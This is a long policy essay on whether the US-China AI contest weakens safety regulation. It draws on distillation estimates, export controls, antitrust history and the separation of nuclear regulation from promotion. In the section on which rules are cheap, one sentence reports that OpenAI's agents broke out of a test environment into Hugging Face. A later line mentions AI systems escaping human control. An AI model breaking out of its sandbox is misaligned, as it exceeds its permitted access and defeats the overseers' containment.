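Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones but stay within a year of them. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign involving 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

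The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to estimate how much distillation reduces the American lead in AI. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk reports that the institute then used the little evidence available, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what others have measured.

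Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks this focus on distillation overlooks the trade in training environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises and gets a score. Leading American companies pay huge sums for new environments, and companies that follow, often Chinese ones, buy the same environments later at a steep discount. The House committee's report partly supports his view, since the committee also found American firms supplying data that trains Chinese models. ChinaTalk calls all of these advantages "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind others.

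China can gain by following only while it has someone to follow. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have six fewer months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that delays in *release* would probably do little to reduce the United States' true lead and might even widen it. A Chinese company could also catch up more easily than it could pull ahead, because once it caught up, it would have nobody left to copy and much less compute than its American rivals for its own research.

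The estimate of 6.5 months is rough and may already be out of date. Anthropic has early evidence that new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. Chinese companies can still see much of what an American model does when it writes code, because the model's edits and tests run on the customer's computer. If the safeguards work and the American lead does not grow over the next year, then copying mattered less than the Institute for Progress thinks, and Chinese companies would be less likely to slow down when American ones did.

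### Export controls as a way to buy time

Amodei wants to extend the United States' lead so that the country has time to be careful. In his September essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to stop chip smuggling and the renting of chips in other countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as writing that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

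Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if American and Chinese companies are nearly level, each will feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to make rules. It says that closing the loopholes in chip controls and curbing distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end of that range is plausible, because it is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress expects from compute alone. The upper end would require the American advantage in compute to grow.

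Alexander uses the institute's projections to argue that chips matter far more than safety rules. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add about ten times as much, and if it also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, about twice as much. A rule that raises training costs by 2% would have a trivial effect by comparison. Alexander finds it odd that Sacks fought safety rules for the sake of the race while working to loosen chip controls. In practice, the sales have mattered less than projected because China has avoided buying the H200 chips that Trump offered.

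Chip controls may be weaker than these ratios imply. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one company to train a leading model. When the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, China could match them despite having far fewer chips overall. The article projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030, so China should find it harder to get around the controls this way if requirements keep growing.

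Abiri doubts that export controls can preserve a lead, because shortages push Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained one of its models for a reported $6 million on chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American rules. But companies with more compute can run more experiments to find such efficiencies themselves, and they can copy the ones that Chinese companies publish. The measured gap suggests that controls have slowed China's progress but not stopped it.

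China can respond to tighter export controls by restricting rare earths, which American missiles, drones and other high-tech products need. Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and Washington has done little to prevent it. Beijing attacked Amodei's plan as Cold War thinking, so controls meant to allow time for caution may make it harder to agree on caution with China.

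*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of treating its views on China as articles of faith and ignoring evidence against them. One gap in the case for a longer lead is that it allows caution without ensuring it. The United States has been ahead throughout, and Congress has still not passed a safety law for frontier models. A government that gains a year might use it for testing, or might decide that it is winning and should keep going.

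### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up

In his November essay, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The table shows how much of the lead one wait would use up, and how many waits would use up all of it, assuming that China continues at the same speed and American developers make no progress during the wait.

| | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
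|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 days | One third; gone after 3 waits | One sixth; gone after 6 waits |
| Wait of 90 days | One half; gone after 2 waits | One quarter; gone after 4 waits |

A single wait leaves the country ahead in every case, but on these assumptions a rule requiring a wait for each new generation of models would soon erase its lead. If a much stronger model arrived every six months, 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead within about a year.

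These assumptions are pessimistic, though. American developers could spend the wait fixing faults and experimenting with older models, so they would lose less than 60 to 90 days of progress. Chinese developers might slow down too. If each American delay set them back half as long as it set the Americans back, the lead would last through twice as many waits. If China imposed the same wait when its own models reached the same level, the lead would not shrink, because both countries would lose the same amount of time.

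The effect of a wait also depends on whether it is shorter than the lead. If it is, American companies start using the new model for research before any Chinese company has one as good. If the real lead over Moonshot were only 64 days, Moonshot would catch up 26 days before a 90-day wait ended. American companies that rely on their models for much of their research could then fall behind by more than 26 days, because Moonshot would be using its model to speed up its own research while they waited.

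A limit on compute would shorten the American lead. On the Institute for Progress's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in compute is equivalent to 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of American compute for research would take away a little over three months, about half of today's lead if China went on gaining as much from copying. Parrack thinks the United States could absorb this loss. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could then match its rival's speed with only part of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

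Parrack's argument is weaker if a model's quality matters more than the number of copies. Many copies of a model that cannot find a particular flaw may lose to a model that can. A slowdown that shrinks the lead without ending it could also produce the close race that Anthropic fears, with both sides tempted to cut corners. Amodei accepts a limited slowdown but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get to the most powerful systems first. The blogger thezvi, who wants stricter rules than Amodei, thinks the American lead is large enough to make that risk manageable.

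### Which rules are cheap

Testing, incident reports, whistleblower protection and published safety policies appear to delay AI companies by days or weeks, if the regulator has enough staff and a deadline. A competing government has no good reason to reject them for slowing companies down. Security rules may cause longer delays, since guarding a model against spies slows down the people who work on it, but they also protect the country's lead.

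Delays before release fall in the middle. Companies lose sales, but the country may lose very little of its lead, because Chinese companies also have to wait to learn from the new models. However, delays don't prevent harm from models that a company is already using internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

Limits on training and on using new models for research do address that danger, but they delay AI development by months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a serious accident is, which nobody can yet estimate well. But a government that refuses to test models because a pause would set it back too far is rejecting one rule for the delay that another would cause.

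Better measurements would narrow the disagreement about how much of its lead a country loses to safety rules. Companies could record when each model was ready for release, when they released it, and the reason for any gap, so that officials could see how much of the delay came from a rule. CAISI could use private tests to compare Chinese models with the best unreleased American ones. The most useful evidence would show whether China slows down when America does. American companies release some models at once and hold others back for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If Chinese companies take longer to match the models held back, counting from the day each was finished, then delay slows China too. If the time is the same for both groups, Sacks is right to count every month of delay against America's lead.

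## Whether governments in a contest do regulate their companies less

If the models of rivalry are right, a government competing with others will often regulate its companies less than it otherwise would. American antitrust law is a useful test of this because a suit can break up a company that the armed forces depend on, and court records often show what the military asked for and whether it succeeded. Antitrust law protects competition rather than safety, but enforcing it creates a similar conflict because it can weaken a company that the government wants to be strong.

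### Antitrust suits in the Second World War

Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, saw by July 1940 that preparations for war threatened his work. *The Antitrust Legacy of Thurman Arnold* (Waller, 2004) describes how he tried to show that antitrust helped national defence. His best example was a 1929 deal in which Standard Oil left artificial rubber to the German company I.G. Farben in return for control of the world oil market. The deal held back American production of artificial rubber, which the military badly needed. Arnold was ready to bring criminal charges, but Standard Oil used its influence with the War Department, and he had to accept a settlement that freed some patents and included a $50,000 fine.

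In March 1942 President Roosevelt approved a procedure for postponing antitrust cases. He wrote in *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War* (1942) that the antitrust laws would become "quite academic" without victory. To postpone a case, the secretary of war or the navy had to study it with the attorney general and conclude that pursuing it would endanger the war effort. Cases of fraud against the government could not be postponed, companies could still face prosecution later, and the attorney general was to publish each decision.

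In practice the war authorities vetoed many cases, including some about conduct before the war. Many executives of the accused companies were by then helping to plan war production. Arnold also tried to prosecute the railways for fixing prices and to indict Averell Harriman, the chairman of Union Pacific, but the government quashed the indictment, citing national defence. Roosevelt then moved Arnold to a judgeship.

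The war was clearly the main reason for the outcome in most of these cases, though the companies' influence in Washington contributed. Enforcement revived after 1945, with a vigorous campaign against international cartels. Roosevelt's procedure worked as a postponement because the war ended. The contest over AI has no obvious end, so a government that put off regulating its companies until it had won might never regulate them.

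### The AT&T settlement of 1956

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, to make it give up its equipment maker, Western Electric. Greene (1983), the judge who later oversaw AT&T's break-up, recounts what happened next in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, drawing on a congressional investigation.

AT&T asked the Defense Department for help in 1952, during the Korean War. The company's lawyers argued that the case was distracting executives from defence projects. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett asked the attorney general to postpone the case indefinitely, although nobody in his department had independently checked whether a trial would interfere with defence work. The attorney general refused.

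AT&T had more success with the Eisenhower administration. In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's top lawyer that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the lawyer's memo. That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to write a memo explaining why the department should want the case to end. AT&T wrote it to look like the department's own work. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a nearly identical letter to Brownell, warning that separating Western Electric from AT&T would harm vital national interests.

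The settlement of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its patents and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications. The telephone regulator had also told the Justice Department, after AT&T lobbied each commissioner, that separating the two companies was not essential.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave officials a respectable reason to settle with AT&T, but it probably wasn't the only reason they did. The military's request failed during a war, then succeeded under a new president whose attorney general already wanted to end the case. AT&T wrote what Wilson signed, though the Defense Department may have sincerely believed it.

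### The break-up the Pentagon could not stop

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the trial began in January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the suit because he thought a break-up would endanger military communications. Commerce Department officials thought the country needed AT&T intact to compete with Japan's growing telecommunications industry. A task force from several departments, including Defense and Commerce but not Justice, formally advised Reagan to drop the case, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

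The Pentagon had again relied on AT&T, this time for a study of breaking up the company. Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, found that nearly all the study's technical material came from AT&T. Nobody at the agency that wrote the study seemed able to check that material, and the one official who claimed to have the expertise was a lawyer. AT&T was also the only private company that officials allowed to comment on the draft. Greene accepted the study as evidence because the Pentagon had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight. He also criticised Pentagon officials for directly helping a company that the government was suing.

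William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, continued the case. Attorney General William French Smith supported him, mainly because Smith resented other departments interfering in his own. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the break-up took effect two years later.

The break-up is good evidence that a government in a contest can act against an important company. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union militarily and with Japan economically, and the defence secretary predicted harm to national security, but the break-up still went ahead. The settlement dealt with part of his concern by requiring the separated local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. A government can use a condition like this to meet a real military need without giving up the rest of a policy.

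The case also depended on who had the power to decide. Reagan could have ordered Baxter to stop, and most of the departments that advised him wanted him to. If the task force had decided, AT&T would probably not have been broken up.

### Qualcomm and the contest over 5G

Qualcomm makes chips that connect phones to mobile networks, and it would sell them only to phone makers that also paid to license its patents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, and in May 2019 a federal judge ruled that this and other practices were illegal. She ordered Qualcomm to renegotiate its licences worldwide. Qualcomm appealed and asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime.

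The Justice, Defense and Energy departments supported Qualcomm. In declarations attached to the Justice Department's *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019), officials warned that the order would leave Qualcomm with less money for research, which could let China gain influence over the technical standards for 5G mobile networks. Ellen Lord, an under secretary of defence, said that even a short-term loss of competitiveness could harm national security. The Energy Department's Max Everett feared that foreign companies would make irreversible gains within two years.

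In August 2019 the appeals court suspended the main parts of the order. It called the case unique because "the government itself is divided" (quoted by the Essential Patent Blog). The Register (2019) attributed the suspension to this disagreement. A year later the court overturned the entire original ruling because it found that Qualcomm's practices did not break competition law.

National security therefore helped Qualcomm win a delay, but it was not the court's reason for the final decision. It was also only one of the government's objections. In most of its filing, the Justice Department argued that the judge had misunderstood competition law, for example by treating high prices as illegal in themselves. Koenig (2019) reported in *FTC Facing Qualcomm Alone As Trump Admin. Turns On Case* that the department had earlier avoided taking a position on whether Qualcomm's practices were legal.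 The department might have opposed the ruling even if China had no 5G industry.

### A wider set of cases

O'Keefe, in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI*, examined 12 American antitrust cases in which national security influenced the outcome. He found that when security and economic considerations conflicted, the economic ones had come to matter more over time, and that the president often played an important part in settling the conflict.

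Enforcing antitrust law did not always conflict with military needs. In 1940 the Justice Department sued the American lens maker Bausch & Lomb, which had agreed not to sell abroad without permission from its German partner, Carl Zeiss. According to Waller, the companies threatened the War Department with delays unless the government dropped the suit, but the threat failed. The settlement left Bausch & Lomb with patents for military instruments, so enforcing the law probably helped the military.

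O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI and at an Oxford research centre, warns that so few cases leave a lot of uncertainty. He also looked for cases in which security had mattered, so the study doesn't show how often officials enforced the law against important companies without anyone raising security. Some requests from the military may have left no public record.

### Strict laws passed during the Cold War

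Between 1962 and 1976 Congress passed many of the country's main safety and environmental laws. On 10 October 1962, six days before he learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy signed a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. Federal standards for car safety followed in 1966, the Clean Air Act and a workplace safety law in 1970, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and a law on toxic chemicals in 1976. The Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut some of their main exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years, though they later got more time.

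A contest with another superpower doesn't prevent strict regulation in general. But few people thought the Cold War depended on drug companies or carmakers, and Soviet companies weren't taking customers from them. Officials say the contest with China depends on AI companies, so the pressure to regulate them lightly should be stronger. Nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote as well as regulate, is a closer comparison.

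The Clean Air Act also let the president exempt a federal source of pollution from its rules if this was in the country's "paramount interest". Congress could therefore regulate industry strictly while keeping the military free to act. The European Union later did something similar by excluding military systems from its AI Act.

### AI rules in four places

Rivalry alone does not determine how strictly governments regulate AI. If it did, the United States and China would have the weakest rules. But China reviews models before companies offer them to the public, while Britain, which is far less involved in the contest, has no law on frontier models.

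| | Checks on new models | What the government relaxed | Where it is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Compulsory assessment and filing before public release | Several duties in its 2023 draft rules | Political content |
| European Union | Compulsory risk assessment, testing and incident reports for the most powerful models | Timetable for "high-risk" uses; a planned liability law | Manipulative systems; the most powerful models |
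| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing by a government institute | A promised law on the most powerful models | Harmful online content |
| United States | Voluntary federal review | Biden's reporting requirements | Foreign access to models that can hack |

**China.** In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI systems that generate text, images and other content. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final rules, published that July, only required companies to take effective measures to improve their data, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted models that companies did not offer to the public in mainland China. The internet regulator had written the draft alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final rules, including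 those responsible for industry, technology and economic planning.

The law professor Angela Zhang calls China's approach to regulating AI strategically lenient. In her view, the rules do little to protect the Chinese public and mainly signal the state's support for the industry. The leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but also increase the risk of accidents.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the United States cannot use China as an excuse for having no rules of its own. They point out that in China more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, companies must label AI-generated content, and the internet regulator can fine or suspend companies that break the rules.

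China's reviews focus on a model's output to the public, especially about politics. A company can pass without showing that its model would be safe as an agent inside the company's own network. We also can't judge from the 700 filings how strict the reviews are unless we know how many models failed. Zhang's claim therefore still seems right for many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, though not for political speech.

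China's rivalry with the United States can also lead to stricter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Zhang's earlier argument that Beijing's crackdown on internet platforms pushed large technology companies towards fields such as AI and driverless cars. On that account, the government was harsher with businesses that did little for the contest than with those that could help it win.

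**The European Union.** The EU has the broadest AI law of the four but has been retreating from parts of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Companies whose AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, would have until August 2028. The Commission had also withdrawn a planned law to help people claim compensation for harm done by AI.

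European officials openly connect these changes with competitiveness. But the technical standards that companies need to comply with the high-risk rules were late, dozens of large European companies had asked for a delay, and the Trump administration was pressing for lighter rules. Any of these might have led the Commission to act even without a contest between Europe and China.

The EU also kept some important rules despite the retreat. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks, test their models and report incidents, and the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. A separate law makes developers liable for defective AI products even if they were not careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

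Europe may find it easier to keep its rules on frontier models because most companies that make these models are American, so weaker rules would win few sales for European companies. The negotiations over the AI Act partly support this explanation. In late 2023 France and Germany, which had promising developers in Mistral and Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. They won some concessions, but the final law still included binding duties.

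**The United Kingdom.** Before the 2024 election the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise that July but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. British newspapers reported that ministers were waiting partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Ministers also hoped that AI investment would help a weak economy. Britain may therefore have held back more to please an ally and attract its companies than out of fear of a rival.

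The United States has no binding federal law on the safety of frontier models, although some states have their own. The White House accord added only voluntary promises. But the federal government can act quickly when it sees a threat to national security. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any compulsory licence for new models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around the limits on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not immediately tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

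Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. They think it was a mistake because it showed foreign customers that they could suddenly lose access to American models. The Chinese company Z.ai released a new model the next day and advertised that anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The ban also threatened to lock many of Anthropic's own engineers out of its best models, since up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born.

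The Commerce Department later reversed its ban on Fable 5, but officials had been willing to stop a leading American company from selling its best products, which suggests they were not simply afraid of slowing American companies. However, they were trying to keep a dangerous capability away from foreigners, and the ban did not require Anthropic to make its models safer for Americans.

### How far rivalry explains the differences

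The prediction fits how the four governments have changed their policies better than it fits how strict their rules are now. China softened its draft in 2023, and by the end of 2025 the United States had cancelled its reporting requirements, Britain had put off its bill and the Commission had moved to delay parts of the AI Act. Officials in all four places said they wanted their country to lead in AI or benefit more from it. But companies were lobbying for lighter rules at the same time, and Trump's return to office changed American policy and put pressure on America's allies. We can't separate these causes by comparing four governments that influence one another.

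Ideology and political institutions also affect how much a government regulates. Congress was debating a general data privacy law long before officials spoke of an AI race with China, and it still has not passed one. Members disagree about whether a privacy law should override state laws, much as they do about AI. Congress might therefore have failed to pass an AI safety law even without a foreign rival. The Chinese government was controlling online speech long before chatbots existed, so it did not need a new reason to control chatbots' output.

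The clearest pattern is that the two main rivals, China and the United States, regulate strictly when their own governments feel threatened. China's leaders fear political dissent, so companies must keep it out of their models' answers. American officials fear cyberattacks by foreign powers, so they restricted models that might help carry them out. If this continues, rules against theft and foreign misuse should be easier to pass than rules against public harms that build up slowly or that officials doubt will happen. The risk of AI systems escaping human control could fall into either group, depending on whether officials come to see it as a threat to the state.

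Better evidence about motives may take years to appear. The public learned who had really written Wilson's 1953 letter only because a House subcommittee investigated the AT&T settlement and published its report in 1959. The Justice Department refused to hand over its files, so the subcommittee got many of its documents from AT&T.

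## Separating the regulator from the promoter: the nuclear record

From 1954 to 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then gave the regulation of civilian reactors to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but let the weapons plants continue to regulate themselves. So while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, only the civilian half of its nuclear industry had an outside regulator.

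### One commission with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended a secret government monopoly and opened nuclear power to private companies. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which continued to make weapons, to encourage these companies and protect the public from radiation. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), an official history, calls the three jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

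The country did not urgently need the electricity, and Walker traces the hurry mainly to fear of falling behind other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that would draw countries in need of energy towards Moscow if the Soviets won. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that unnecessary regulation would destroy the industry before it could develop. The commissioners also considered safety, because they knew that a serious accident could have the same effect. But according to Walker, AEC officials more readily assumed that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

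In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they did not have enough information to say the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. The commissioners granted a conditional permit on 2 August, by three votes to one. One of the three, Harold Vance, admitted they would not ordinarily have granted one, but said waiting might delay a very important programme.

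According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld its advisers' report from Michigan's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. The AEC offered the committee a copy on the condition that it keep the contents confidential, but the committee refused. Ten years later, in October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

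In 1957, Congress responded to the permit by making the advisers' reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor. The oversight committee's staff also considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty today, since it would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

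### The cooling tests and other complaints

Orders for reactors boomed in the late 1960s. According to a later NRC history, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600%. Getting a construction permit took about a year at the start of this period and more than 18 months at the end, and one power company executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

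The new reactors were also much larger than the old ones. By 1967 the AEC's experts had concluded that if the core of a large reactor melted, the containment building might not hold. Safety then depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water, and nobody had tested such a system properly. The AEC nevertheless moved money from research on emergency cooling to the fast breeder reactor, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

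In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally tested emergency cooling on a nine-inch, electrically heated model of a reactor core. About 90% of the water ran out of the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed a lot from a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from its congressional committee while a task force worked on new rules. At the time, power companies wanted faster licences, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. When the results became public, critics demanded that the AEC stop licensing reactors. Public hearings on the cooling rules lasted 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about them.

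The AEC had other critics. It refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants released into lakes and rivers, and opposed bills that would give it this power without holding coal plants to the same conditions. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". That June the AEC proposed cutting the limit on radiation released by reactors by a factor of about 100, after two scientists at a laboratory it funded warned of thousands of extra cancers. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes this as a retreat. The industry had to change little, however, because most plants already released less than 3% of the old limit. Most radiation experts also thought the two scientists had greatly overstated the danger.

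James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg in 1971, tried to reform the AEC without splitting it. He told people at an industry meeting that they should not expect the AEC to fight their battles, and that the agency's job was to act as a referee. Environmentalists welcomed the speech, but disputes over cooling systems and nuclear waste continued.

### What Congress split, and why

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Critics wanted stricter regulation. Nixon, facing an Arab oil embargo, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and do it faster, and the split became law partly because it promised that speed.

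The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". In 1969 the division received 3.8% of the AEC's spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors ($9 million of $239 million). By 1974 its share had risen to 14%. The committee also objected that the administration's bill would have made the new regulator rely on the developers' staff or outside contractors for safety research. It wanted the regulator to have its own research managers and access to the developers' laboratories, because otherwise the promoter would still control much of what the regulator knew.

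President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. *Atomic Fission*, the official history of the split, records that both successor agencies began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The NRC took over regulating civilian reactors, and a new research agency took over nearly everything else, including the weapons programme. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

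### Three Mile Island

After the split, nobody responsible for developing reactors could overrule the NRC's safety staff, but most of that staff had come from the AEC. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated, and its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quotes an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

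The investigators found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy had survived. If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license a plant without solving it. Inspectors often failed to make checks of their own, and nobody systematically searched accident reports for patterns. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. President Carter kept the five but gave their chairman more power.

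After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC suspended new operating licences for almost a year, put at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and set up an office to study malfunctions. Valves had stuck in a similar way at other plants, but nobody had passed on the lesson. These reforms followed an accident four years after regulation was separated from promotion, so separation alone had not made the regulator strict. It probably made the reforms easier, though, because the agency suspending licences was no longer responsible for getting reactors built.

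Supporters of nuclear power think the NRC later became too strict. A regulator takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has reason to be overcautious. Their best evidence is that the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two approved since then have entered commercial operation. But power companies had stopped ordering reactors by the end of 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident and the stricter rules that followed. High interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity had already made new plants less attractive.

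### The White House wants speed again

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) sets out its terms. The NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extensions for old ones within 12, and can collect only limited fees if it takes longer. The government aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The order also requires the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety, which returns to the regulator some of the concerns that Congress separated from regulation in 1974.

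AI is one reason for the hurry. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told senators in May 2026 that the country urgently needed more energy for AI data centres and industry, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The contest over AI has therefore put pressure on the nuclear industry's safety regulator.

The White House has also taken more control of the NRC. NPR's *Trump tightens control of independent agency overseeing nuclear safety* (2025) reported that the NRC must now send new safety rules to the White House, which may edit them. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had spoken up for the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The Supreme Court ruled on the independence of such agencies in 2026. According to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*, Seth Cohen, a lawyer working on nuclear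 policy for the administration, told Energy Department staff to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

The NRC has become faster. It finished new rules for advanced reactors 21 months before Congress's deadline, and it approved construction of a small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). The article defends the changes, pointing out that a much larger NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors in Georgia around 2010. Most of the people the GAO interviewed were not worried about safety. But the GAO said it was too soon to tell whether the new methods made up for the lost staff, and one commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress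 that the most experienced people were the ones leaving.

Other changes weaken outside checks. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reported a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, though the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. In November the NRC moved to narrow the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning the AEC overrode in 1956. Unless serious objections arrive in time, the committee will stop seeing every application to extend a plant's licence in February 2027. It will also lose the right to propose a safety rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

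Other orders signed the same day let the Energy and Defense departments authorise reactors on federal land to power military bases and AI data centres, with no direct role for the NRC (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). The Energy Department then cut more than 750 pages from its own reactor safety orders, about two thirds of their length. It showed the new versions to the companies but not to the public, as NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reported. The department said the cuts would not reduce safety.

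Since October 2026 companies have been able to use test results from these projects in applications to the NRC for commercial licences, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC says it will still review each application independently. But Nieh has said the agency will not repeat the Energy Department's fuel tests, so it will depend on the promoter for some of its evidence, which the Senate committee had tried to prevent in 1974.

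Serious reactor accidents are so rare that we can't judge the new policy's safety from 18 months without one. We can see more clearly how much of the separation has lasted. The NRC still exists, publishes its rules and licenses commercial reactors, and Crowell could warn Congress in public about its loss of staff. The 1974 split stopped officials in charge of developing reactors from overruling safety staff inside a single agency. It gave much less protection against a president who wanted speed, because he could fire commissioners, review their rules and send projects to another department.

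### The weapons plants

The NRC never regulated the factories that made nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owned these plants and hired private contractors to run them. It set the production targets, wrote the safety rules and checked whether the contractors followed them, mostly in secret.

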